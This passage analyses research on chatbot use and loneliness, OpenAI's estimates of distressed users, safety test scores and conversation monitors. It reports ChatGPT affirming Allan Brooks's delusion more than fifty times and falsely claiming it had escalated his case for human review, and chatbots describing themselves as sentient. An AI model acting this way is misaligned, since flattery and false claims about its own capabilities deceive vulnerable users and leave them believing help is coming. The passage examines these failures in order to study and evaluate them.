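Fang and colleagues allowed for this by adjusting for each person's starting level, and longer use still predicted less socialising at the end. This rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which the heavy users were just as isolated at the start as at the end. It cannot account for events during the study. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 participants go through a break-up in the second week, stop seeing the friends they shared with their partner, and lose a point on the socialising scale. They also talk to ChatGPT for half an hour every night, which does them no harm and may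 help. They now make up half of the heaviest-using tenth, whose average score falls by half a point even if nobody else in it changes.

Changes over time can mislead in another way. Participants who began with low socialising scores tended to improve, and those who began with high ones tended to decline. Phang and colleagues point out that this can happen without any effect from the chatbot, because some people fill in the first questionnaire during an unusually quiet or busy week and are closer to their usual level by the end of the month.

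Loneliness and chatbot use may also each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), the results suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and that doing so may make them lonelier over time. Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys like these can establish which change came first, but something else in a person's life could still cause both changes.

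MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, the trial's lead author, and her colleagues were wary of people concluding that more use will necessarily do harm. The joint summary describes the link as a correlation.

### Whether the evidence justified break reminders

OpenAI's safety researchers suggested break reminders because of the heavy-use result, but the company put them off until August. Some colleagues had objected that the study was too small and poorly designed.

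The objection has some force. The heaviest tenth of participants was only about 98 people, and nobody had assigned them to use ChatGPT heavily, so the trial did not prove that long sessions cause loneliness. But a company can reasonably add a dismissible reminder on weaker evidence than it would need for a stricter measure, such as capping everyone's time. An unnecessary reminder would have made some users close a pop-up, whereas if the researchers were right, OpenAI left people in very long sessions without a prompt for months, including the spring when some of them lost touch with reality.

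OpenAI could also have used the reminders to get the evidence its sceptics wanted. It could have shown them to a random half of a group of volunteers, then given everyone the four questionnaires to learn whether the reminders shortened sessions and whether people were better off as a result. Phang and colleagues argue that users should consent to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, so an ordinary A/B test would not have been appropriate, but OpenAI could have used a consenting group like the one it had just recruited for the trial.

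The reminders were based on the assumption that the people at risk were those with the longest and most emotional conversations. A later trial suggests that others may be at risk too.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular chatbot users to stop, whereas the MIT trial had asked people to use a chatbot. In May and June 2026 they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Participants answered five surveys during the trial, plus short daily ones about whom they had seen and for how long.

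Most participants were not looking for a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of them, and a fifth had never used it for social purposes. In the conversation histories the team collected, only 3.2% of topics were about relationships or personal reflection.

The table compares the fourteen-day group with the one-day group. It gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. The p column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if giving up AI had no effect.

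| Outcome | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Number of people interacted with each day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.02 |

The effect on loneliness is small. A reduction of a tenth of a standard deviation would leave someone of average loneliness less lonely than about 54% of people. One person would hardly notice that, but across hundreds of millions of users it could matter more than a severe effect on a few thousand. Mood and general wellbeing did not measurably change. The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, though the gap between the groups widened over time.

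Zhao and colleagues think that AI replaces small occasions for contact. Before ChatGPT, a person who wanted a recipe might have phoned her mother, and one who was stuck on a report might have walked over to a colleague's desk, and both would have got some company without looking for it. The fourteen-day group were asked afterwards how their social lives had changed. In 7.7% of responses, people explicitly mentioned turning to others for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, and in 18.8% they described seeking more interaction generally. In another 9.2% they mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which suggests that part of the benefit came from spending less time on a screen. In 42.3% they reported little or no change.

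An experiment with students also suggests that it matters whether people are talking to another person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that texting a fellow student for two weeks reduced loneliness, while a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary.

Zhao and colleagues' results also complicate the March finding about heavy users. If loneliness rose steadily with time spent on a chatbot, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but people's usual daily time made no difference to the size of the effect. Loneliness did fall more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Perhaps the effect depends on how far someone has got out of the habit of asking other people, in which case minutes per day would be a poor guide to who is affected. The comparison has a weakness, because participants estimated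 their own daily time and the trial excluded anyone who used ChatGPT only briefly.

### Why conversation classifiers could not detect this

Suppose Ruth's hollandaise splits and she asks ChatGPT how to rescue it, when a year ago she would have called her sister. OpenAI's broad classifiers detect no loneliness, vulnerability or dependence in her question, so the narrower classifiers never run, and the conversation is counted among the great majority without emotional use. Every label is correct, but the log doesn't show that Ruth used ChatGPT instead of calling her sister, and that change is what matters for her wellbeing.

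A more accurate classifier would not help, because the text does not show whether ChatGPT has replaced another person. Another user might send the same question while her sister stands beside her at the stove. OpenAI's finding that affective cues are rare is therefore good evidence of how often people confide in ChatGPT, but little evidence of how often it replaces other people. The MIT trial could not have detected this replacement either, because every participant had a chatbot to consult, including those assigned to talk about budgeting.

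Researchers can detect an effect of this kind only by comparing AI users with people who have stopped using AI or never started. Zhao and colleagues note that people who have never used it are becoming harder to find, so the remaining option is to ask users to stop.

### How far to trust the deactivation trial

Participants knew they were being paid to go without AI for two weeks, so they may have expected to become more sociable, and may have made an effort to socialize or overstated how much they did. The researchers tried to limit this by having the control group give up AI for one day, but that is a much weaker prompt than two weeks. Nobody independently checked how many people participants had seen.

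The groups also differed in pay and dropout rates. Participants who kept to the full fourteen days earned an $80 bonus, against $5.71 for a single day, which probably helps explain why 86% of the fourteen-day group finished the trial but only 74% of the control group did. If busy, sociable people were more likely to leave the control group, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues used statistical methods that allow for missing answers, but these work only if the answers people gave are a good guide to the missing ones. The trial may also have underestimated the effect of complete abstinence, because about a fifth of those who finished the fourteen-day condition had used AI at some point when they weren't supposed to.

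The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found for loneliness. An estimate that only just reaches significance in such a trial is quite likely to be too high. The researchers also departed from their preregistered analysis to use all the survey waves, although they report that a version closer to the original plan gave similar estimates.

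Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely and reported using AI less than the control group did. This later result needs particular care because only 442 of the original 625 participants answered that survey, and among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was not significant. The habit of asking people may have outlasted the ban, or those who had enjoyed the experience may have been more likely to reply.

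Finally, the trial included only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week. This excluded people who could not do their jobs without it, and probably also those most attached to it, who were the main concern of the March studies. Giving up AI also differs from never having used it. People who suddenly lose access take questions to their colleagues that they might, after a few months, learn to answer by themselves or with a search engine. The widening gap in socialising suggests that this had not happened by day fourteen, but it would take a longer trial to find out whether it does.

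Such a trial would not depend on OpenAI's cooperation. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension and records that participants agreed to share. The payments would have come to about $40,000 if every participant had finished and followed the rules.

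## OpenAI's estimates of how many users show distress

Researchers can run a trial like Zhao and colleagues' without an operator's help, but such a trial is too small to count rare emergencies. If 7 in every 10,000 ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a sample of 625 people would probably include none of them. OpenAI has enough conversations to attempt a count. It published its estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a 27 October post about changes to how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

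| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column comes from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* (2025), in which Casey Newton applied the percentages to 800 million weekly users. One person can show several signs and be counted in more than one row, so the total number of users could be anywhere from 1.2 million to just under 3 million.

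The message rates are lower than the user rates partly because most of these users' messages look ordinary. If users with heightened attachment sent an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages would show it. If they sent five times the average, about one in twenty-five would. This calculation doesn't work for the two suicide rates, because the message rate includes implicit signs and the user rate doesn't.

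### Where OpenAI draws the lines

OpenAI sorts conversations using detailed guides it calls taxonomies. Each one lists the signs of one kind of sensitive conversation and describes good and bad replies to it.

The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, and mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood. It also covers milder signs, such as an isolated delusion, but the 0.07% figure includes only possible emergencies. OpenAI left depression out of this category because its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases, so someone who has been too depressed to work for months but isn't suicidal may not appear in any row of the table.

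The user rate for suicide counts only explicit signs, such as a user telling ChatGPT that he has chosen a date. An implicit sign, such as a user's remark that his family would manage better without him, can count only towards the message rate.

The emotional reliance taxonomy separates "healthy engagement" from worrying patterns of use, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Affection for a chatbot is therefore worrying only if it harms the rest of the person's life. This distinction is sensible because if OpenAI treated all warmth as a warning sign, it would train ChatGPT to be distant with lonely people who find it comforting and are no worse off for using it.

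The harm from attachment is much harder to detect in a chat than the attachment itself, because Ruth's messages may look the same whether or not she has given up choir. OpenAI's example of a conversation that indicates reliance includes a user saying he likes talking to AIs "more than real people", which shows a preference but no particular harm.

The published figure is also defined more loosely than the taxonomy. It estimates "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", with no mention of harm to anything else. It probably includes people who are very fond of ChatGPT and have full lives, and it will miss people who have lost touch with their friends but never bring it up. Outsiders can't test how often either happens because the October post only summarises the taxonomies, whereas OpenAI published the exact wording of the classifiers it used in its March study with MIT.

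### Counting a rare condition with an imperfect test

A classifier misses some real cases and flags some people who are fine. Recall is the share of real cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else that it flags. Precision, the share of flagged people who have the condition, depends on both rates and on how common the condition is.

In a footnote, OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. It doesn't publish its error rates, so the rates in the following example are assumptions.

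Suppose that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users really show signs of psychosis or mania, that recall is 90%, and that the false-positive rate is 0.1%.

| Group | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 560,000 | 504,000 |
| Everyone else | 799,440,000 | 799,440 |
| Total | 800,000,000 | 1,303,440 |

The classifier correctly identifies 99.9% of the users who show no signs of distress, but most of the users it flags are false alarms. Of the 1,303,440 users flagged, 504,000 show signs of distress, a precision of about 39%. The raw rate, or share of all users flagged, is 0.16%, more than twice the true prevalence.

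An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this. The raw rate is made up of real cases caught and false alarms:

raw rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (raw rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, that is (0.163% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which gives back 0.07%. But the answer is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. The next table keeps the raw rate at 0.163% and recall at 90%.

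| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected prevalence | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.181% | 1,450,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.126% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.10% | 0.070% | 560,000 |
| 0.15% | 0.014% | 115,000 |

Raising the error rate from 0.10% to 0.15% adds five mistakes per 10,000 people and cuts the estimate by about four-fifths. The estimate is much less sensitive to errors in recall. If recall were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected figure would rise only from 560,000 to 630,000.

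Keeping false positives this low is difficult if one flagged message is enough to count a user. For someone who sends 100 messages a week, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per user allows only about one mistake per 100,000 messages, assuming mistakes are independent.

An operator can avoid estimating the false-positive rate directly by having clinicians check a sample of flagged users. This measures precision, the share of flagged users who are real cases. Prevalence equals the raw rate times precision, divided by recall, the share of real cases that are flagged. If clinicians read 1,000 flagged cases and judged 387 of them real, they would know precision to within about three percentage points. Recall is harder to establish because only one unflagged user in about 14,000 is a missed case in this example, so reviewers would have to read the private chats of 100,000 unflagged people to find about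 seven.

OpenAI doesn't say whether its 0.07% is a raw rate or a corrected one. If it is raw, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%, the true number is about 178,000 people a week instead of 560,000, which would still be ample reason to improve ChatGPT's replies. If the classifier misses most real cases, the true number could be higher than 560,000. OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially.

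False alarms matter more when a person has to act on each flag. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing content they already receive.

### Whether ChatGPT causes the distress

Even a perfect count would not show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal. Gawel reports that severely distressed users are more likely than others to turn to AI for help, so many were probably in distress before they opened the app. On this view, the figures are like the number of calls to a crisis line, which can rise because more people trust the service.

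Newton replied in Platformer that the absolute numbers are disturbing even though the percentages look small. The number of distressed users doesn't show that ChatGPT harms them, but it does mean that even a low rate of bad replies could harm many people. If ChatGPT made matters worse for 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, that would be 12,000 people.

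Judging whether ChatGPT's users are unusually distressed requires a comparable figure for the general population. Newton cites the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, which reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is far above OpenAI's 0.15%, but the charity's figure covers a whole year, one age group and thoughts that people may have told nobody about, while OpenAI's covers one week, all ages and intentions that people typed into a chatbot.

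Converting the weekly figure into a yearly one requires knowing how many users show signs in more than one week. The yearly rate would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week.

Newton hoped OpenAI would publish new figures within six months to a year, to show whether its changes had reduced the harms it was tracking. As of December 2026, it doesn't appear to have done so. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) gives a newer total of more than one billion users a week. At the October 2025 rates, that would mean at least 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million in each of the other groups, but the rates may well have changed.

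A trend in these estimates would be ambiguous. If more people mentioned suicide to ChatGPT in 2026, the chatbot might have become more harmful, or people might have become more willing to confide in it. OpenAI could get better evidence from its A/B tests. If one model drew people into delusions, users randomly assigned to it would begin to show signs of psychosis more often than users assigned to the other model. Classifier errors would affect both groups about equally, so they would distort the comparison much less than they distort a count.

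To have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference in a sign that affects 0.07% of users, OpenAI would need about 2.4 million people in each group, even with a perfect classifier. That is feasible for a product of ChatGPT's size, but the small trials before the April 2025 update would have been of little use. Phang and colleagues argue that people should consent to experiments on their emotional wellbeing. This would limit tests designed to study wellbeing, but it is a weaker objection to checking for harm in tests that the company runs for other reasons.

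Critics also object that OpenAI chooses the categories, applies them and decides what to publish. Irina Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warning that AI companies are more inclined to release analyses that reflect well on them. She notes that OpenAI advertises an improvement of 65 to 80% in the subtitle of its October post. OpenAI did voluntarily disclose that over a million users a week may be planning suicide, and Newton praised it for doing so. But it released those numbers alongside good news about its new model, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have released them otherwise.

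### How well the model responds

The 65 to 80% improvement is in ChatGPT's replies, not in the number of people in distress. Even if ChatGPT answered every suicidal user perfectly, the share of users showing signs of suicidal intent could stay the same. OpenAI measured the replies in three ways.

| Area | Fall in replies that broke its guidelines, live use | Automated score on hard tests, August to October model | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians |
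|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The live-use figures compare the updated GPT-5 with the 15 August version. They are the most relevant to users, but OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 65% fall could mean that bad replies went from 20% of these conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

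The hard tests produced the most dramatic numbers, but they exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old model fails in 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and those 1,000 become the test. The old model will score close to zero. A new model that also fails in 1% of conversations, but in different ones, will score about 99% without being any better overall. OpenAI's tests weren't that extreme, since the August model passed some of them, and the live-use figures suggest much of the improvement was real.

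For the same reason, a score of 92% doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 8% of conversations with psychotic users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the test conversations as close to a worst case. They are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models, so the new model has to break with the pattern those replies set. Estimating a failure rate for ordinary use from such a score would require knowing how common these conversations are and how often the model fails in all the others.

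OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes another method for estimating real-world rates. OpenAI took a broadly representative set of recent conversations with identifying details removed, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break its harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

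### Disagreement among clinicians

For the third measure, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones. They found a substantial improvement, but their baseline was GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the others. The automated scores come from a model applying the same taxonomies that OpenAI used in training, so a high score is good evidence that ChatGPT has learned OpenAI's rules but weaker evidence that the rules are right. The clinicians' judgments provide a check on those scores.

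The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each approved 70% of replies at random, they would agree on 58% of them. The 97% score for emotional reliance doesn't mean that 97% of clinicians would approve of a given reply, because an automated grader can apply one rule consistently even when clinicians disagree.

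One of OpenAI's own examples shows how people can disagree about a response. When a user tells ChatGPT that he prefers it to people, the model thanks him, encourages him to value human company, and asks what makes their conversations feel easier. Newton objects in Platformer that the question invites a compliment and prolongs the chat. But a therapist might ask the same question to find out what the user is missing elsewhere.

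These agreement figures apply only to the replies. OpenAI gives no such figures for its prevalence estimates, such as how often two clinicians would agree that a user's messages show signs of mania.

### Test results since October 2025

The first results on the hard tests after the October update were slightly worse. GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model that OpenAI released in November 2025, scored 88% on mental health, compared with 94% for its predecessor, and 95% on emotional reliance, compared with 99%. Early measurements in live use also suggested that the new model did worse on emotional reliance, but with low statistical confidence.

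Small A/B tests are likely to give low-confidence results. In a group of 100,000 users, about 150 would show heightened attachment in a week. If 5% of those 150 received a bad reply, the comparison between models would depend on seven or eight people.

The November results also show that scores from different reports may not be comparable. The August version of GPT-5 scored 51% on emotional reliance in the October report and 69% two weeks later. The model was the same, so the difference must have come from the test, the grading or chance.

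By 2026 models were doing so well on the fixed conversations that OpenAI added its tests with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for August's update, gives these scores for successive versions of ChatGPT's everyday model:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
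| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm, and the share of replies that broke policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway because live testing had shown no increase in bad replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Live tests are the better guide to ordinary use, but they can easily miss failures that occur only in rare, extreme conversations, which is why OpenAI also runs the harder tests.

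These scores have also shifted between reports, so only scores from the same report are safe to compare. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% on self-harm, about eleven points higher than in the August report.

Emotional reliance remains a weakness of OpenAI's voice models. In a separate set of tests for spoken conversations, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live scored 82% on emotional reliance, down from 88% for the older voice mode, although its self-harm score rose from 89% to 96%.

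In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that all these tests measure only whether a reply broke a policy, when he cares most about whether it helped or harmed the user. A reply that gives a suicidal person a hotline number and little else may break no policy and still leave them feeling dismissed. OpenAI has since tried to address part of this gap with MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed experts and released in September 2026. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI's October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes it alongside the simulated conversations.

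In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. To make the simulations more realistic, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users seek mental health support. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes respond poorly when suicide comes up in creative writing or roleplay.

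## Allan Brooks's conversations and the limits of flagging

Simulated crises help a company test a model before release, but they don't show whether the company will notice when a real user is in trouble or how it will respond.

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, he came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could break the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT advised him to warn the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that he kept asking whether the discovery was real, and that ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that it was. The exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of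 a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini.

### What OpenAI's own classifiers found

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and published the results that October in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He ran classifiers that OpenAI had released as part of its research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that one classifier flagged more than 85% of the ChatGPT messages Adler tested for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and another flagged more than 90% of them for affirming his "uniqueness".

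OpenAI therefore already had classifiers that could detect the problems in these replies. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", and Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said whether it used the classifiers on live conversations.

It is less clear that the classifiers could have distinguished Brooks from other users. Most people ask ChatGPT for things like a recipe or an edited paragraph, which give it little to disagree with. If the agreement classifier flags 80% of replies in ordinary chats, the 85% in Brooks's is unremarkable, but if it flags 10%, the 85% is a strong warning sign. The uniqueness result is probably more telling, because ChatGPT rarely tells someone who wants a recipe that they are one of a kind. Adler had only Brooks's transcripts, so he couldn't compare them with other users' chats, but OpenAI could by running the same classifiers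 on long conversations with users who came to no harm.

A rate for a whole transcript also doesn't show when a warning would have come. A warning on the second day might have spared Brooks most of the ordeal, but by the twentieth day it was nearly over.

A larger collection of transcripts suggests that his experience was not an isolated case. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. But Moore and colleagues also chose their cases by outcome, and they left out transcripts with no sign of delusion. They state that their labels can also apply to conversations without delusions, and that they built their tool to describe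 delusional conversations, not to detect them.

Both of Adler's reported figures concern ChatGPT's messages, not Brooks's, which makes them easier to act on. OpenAI could have concluded that a chatbot that agreed with him this relentlessly was malfunctioning without deciding whether he was ill.

### The report that ChatGPT never sent

Once Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked about the report a few hours later, it answered that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

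This was false. ChatGPT cannot send a conversation to a reviewer or see any flags that automatic systems may have raised. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found the replies so convincing that he wrote to the company to check, and it confirmed that ChatGPT could do neither.

Such a claim is dangerous because someone who thinks he has already raised the alarm has less reason to raise it elsewhere. Adler describes another distressed user, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

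Brooks doubted ChatGPT's assurances and also wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described a "severe psychological impact", warned that others might be less lucky, and offered full transcripts. After an automated screening message, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. He replied that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked for it to go to the trust and safety team or the legal team. The next message explained that chatbots sometimes make things up and suggested that he give bad replies a thumbs-down. He then sent files of excerpts and got another reply that didn't address them.

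A thumbs-down only records that a user disliked one reply, so Brooks could not use it to report that three weeks of replies had convinced him he was saving the world. Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI here, since its support staff handle an enormous number of questions and many are not equipped to help people in crisis. But the staff only needed to recognise that Brooks's message was not about settings and pass it on.

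OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved the model's responses to people in distress. This addresses ChatGPT's responses to Brooks, but not the support team's.

### Who reads flagged conversations

Even a timely flag might not have reached anyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team was then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, though by November 2025 it was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

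OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August, described a small team that reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives a fuller account. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account. Because software can miss intent or nuance, a trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a policy breach that leads to a ban, or send the case for a more detailed investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI tells the police.

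OpenAI has since added Trusted Contact, a feature that lets an adult user name someone for the company to alert about suicide risk. The table summarizes OpenAI's description.

| Sign in the conversation | Who reviews it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to harm others | Trained staff, with further investigation of serious cases | A ban, or referral to the police |
| Risk of suicide, in an adult who has named a contact | A specially trained team | A message to the contact |
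| Acute distress, in a teenager with a linked parent account | Trained reviewers | An alert to the parents |
| Delusions or emotional reliance, with no sign of physical danger | OpenAI describes no human review | ChatGPT's own replies, and break reminders in long sessions |

Brooks would probably still fall in the last row, because he broke no obvious rule and threatened nobody. The main protection for someone like him today is that newer models are better at questioning delusions, so their reliability in very long conversations matters even more.

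Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so that is at most about one referral for every five million users. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the figure could mean that real threats are rare, that reviewers are cautious about calling the police, or that reviewers miss many cases.

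The number of reviewers also limits what OpenAI can do. The tiny team described in the Pulitzer Center's investigation has millions of messages to review. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each person would take about 100,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 2,500 people, not counting false alarms. OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact alerts in under an hour, which is realistic only if far fewer cases reach the team.

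### Why checks on single messages miss harm that builds

At one point Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was just hyping him up. A reviewer who saw only its reassuring answer would have no reason to flag it. The problem was that ChatGPT gave the same answer more than fifty times to a man who was growing more certain and more frightened.

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that most safety tests share this blind spot because they grade a single reply or the end of a short scripted exchange. They compare this approach to an alcohol programme that helps only people who are already visibly jaundiced. A user can also deteriorate without any message being unsafe, by sleeping less, seeing fewer people and thinking about little except the chatbot.

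Longer tests can reveal problems that don't appear in short ones. Morrin and colleagues point to a test of up to 40 turns that OpenAI published in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of good replies about suicide and self-harm as the conversation grew longer, while the October version's share stayed steadier. Most tests are shorter, but real spirals can last for hundreds of exchanges over several weeks.

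One solution is to judge every message in the light of everything before it. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a monitor of this kind, in which a second language model rereads the whole dialogue at each turn and decides whether the user and the chatbot are slipping into a one-sided personal relationship. The cost rises steeply with length. To check a conversation of *n* messages this way, the monitor must read

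1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

messages. For a conversation of 1,000 messages, that is 500,500 instead of 1,000. The longest conversations, which most need checking, are therefore by far the most expensive to check. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time also loses track when the user opens a new chat.

In OpenAI's approach, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model writes a short "safety summary" of earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can draw on it in later chats if a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's hardest tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates for these figures, nor did it for its live-use figures from October 2025. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain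 mistakes, which could make ChatGPT wary of someone without reason. OpenAI limits this risk by keeping the summaries only for a short time and using them only for serious safety concerns. They cover self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or growing dependence.

### What a measure over time would track

To catch a case like Brooks's, OpenAI would have to compare a user's recent behaviour with their earlier behaviour. Ordinary usage logs already contain some of the data for this. If all 300 hours fell within three weeks, Brooks averaged about fourteen hours a day, which OpenAI could have noticed from the logs without a classifier.

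Flagging users by hours alone would also catch Ruth if she had a grant application due on the 31st. She would work late, write about one subject and ignore everything else until she had submitted it. Other measures could help distinguish her from Brooks, but a worrying result on any of them could also have an innocent explanation.

| What changes over several weeks | Where the data would come from | A harmless explanation |
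|---|---|---|
| Hours of use, especially at night | Usage log | A deadline, a night shift or a new baby |
| Share of conversations about one subject | Classifier | A thesis |
| How often the user asks for reassurance, and how often the chatbot simply gives it | Classifier | Nerves before a job interview |
| How certain the user is, and whether contrary evidence still counts | Short questions to the user | The user is right |
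| Sleep, time with other people, hospital admissions | The user, or medical records with consent | An illness or event unrelated to the chatbot |

The rows are more informative in combination than any single row is. Ruth's hours would fall once she had submitted her application, and she would probably welcome a reader who found a flaw in her argument. It is more worrying when a user's hours and certainty both keep rising while the chatbot disagrees less and less.

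Moore and colleagues found another pattern that emerges only over time. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest or affection, the conversation tended to continue for much longer. The researchers cannot tell whether such messages keep people talking or whether people who are already absorbed write more of them. A company could use the pattern as an early sign without knowing the cause, but would need to know it before assuming that a less affectionate chatbot would solve the problem.

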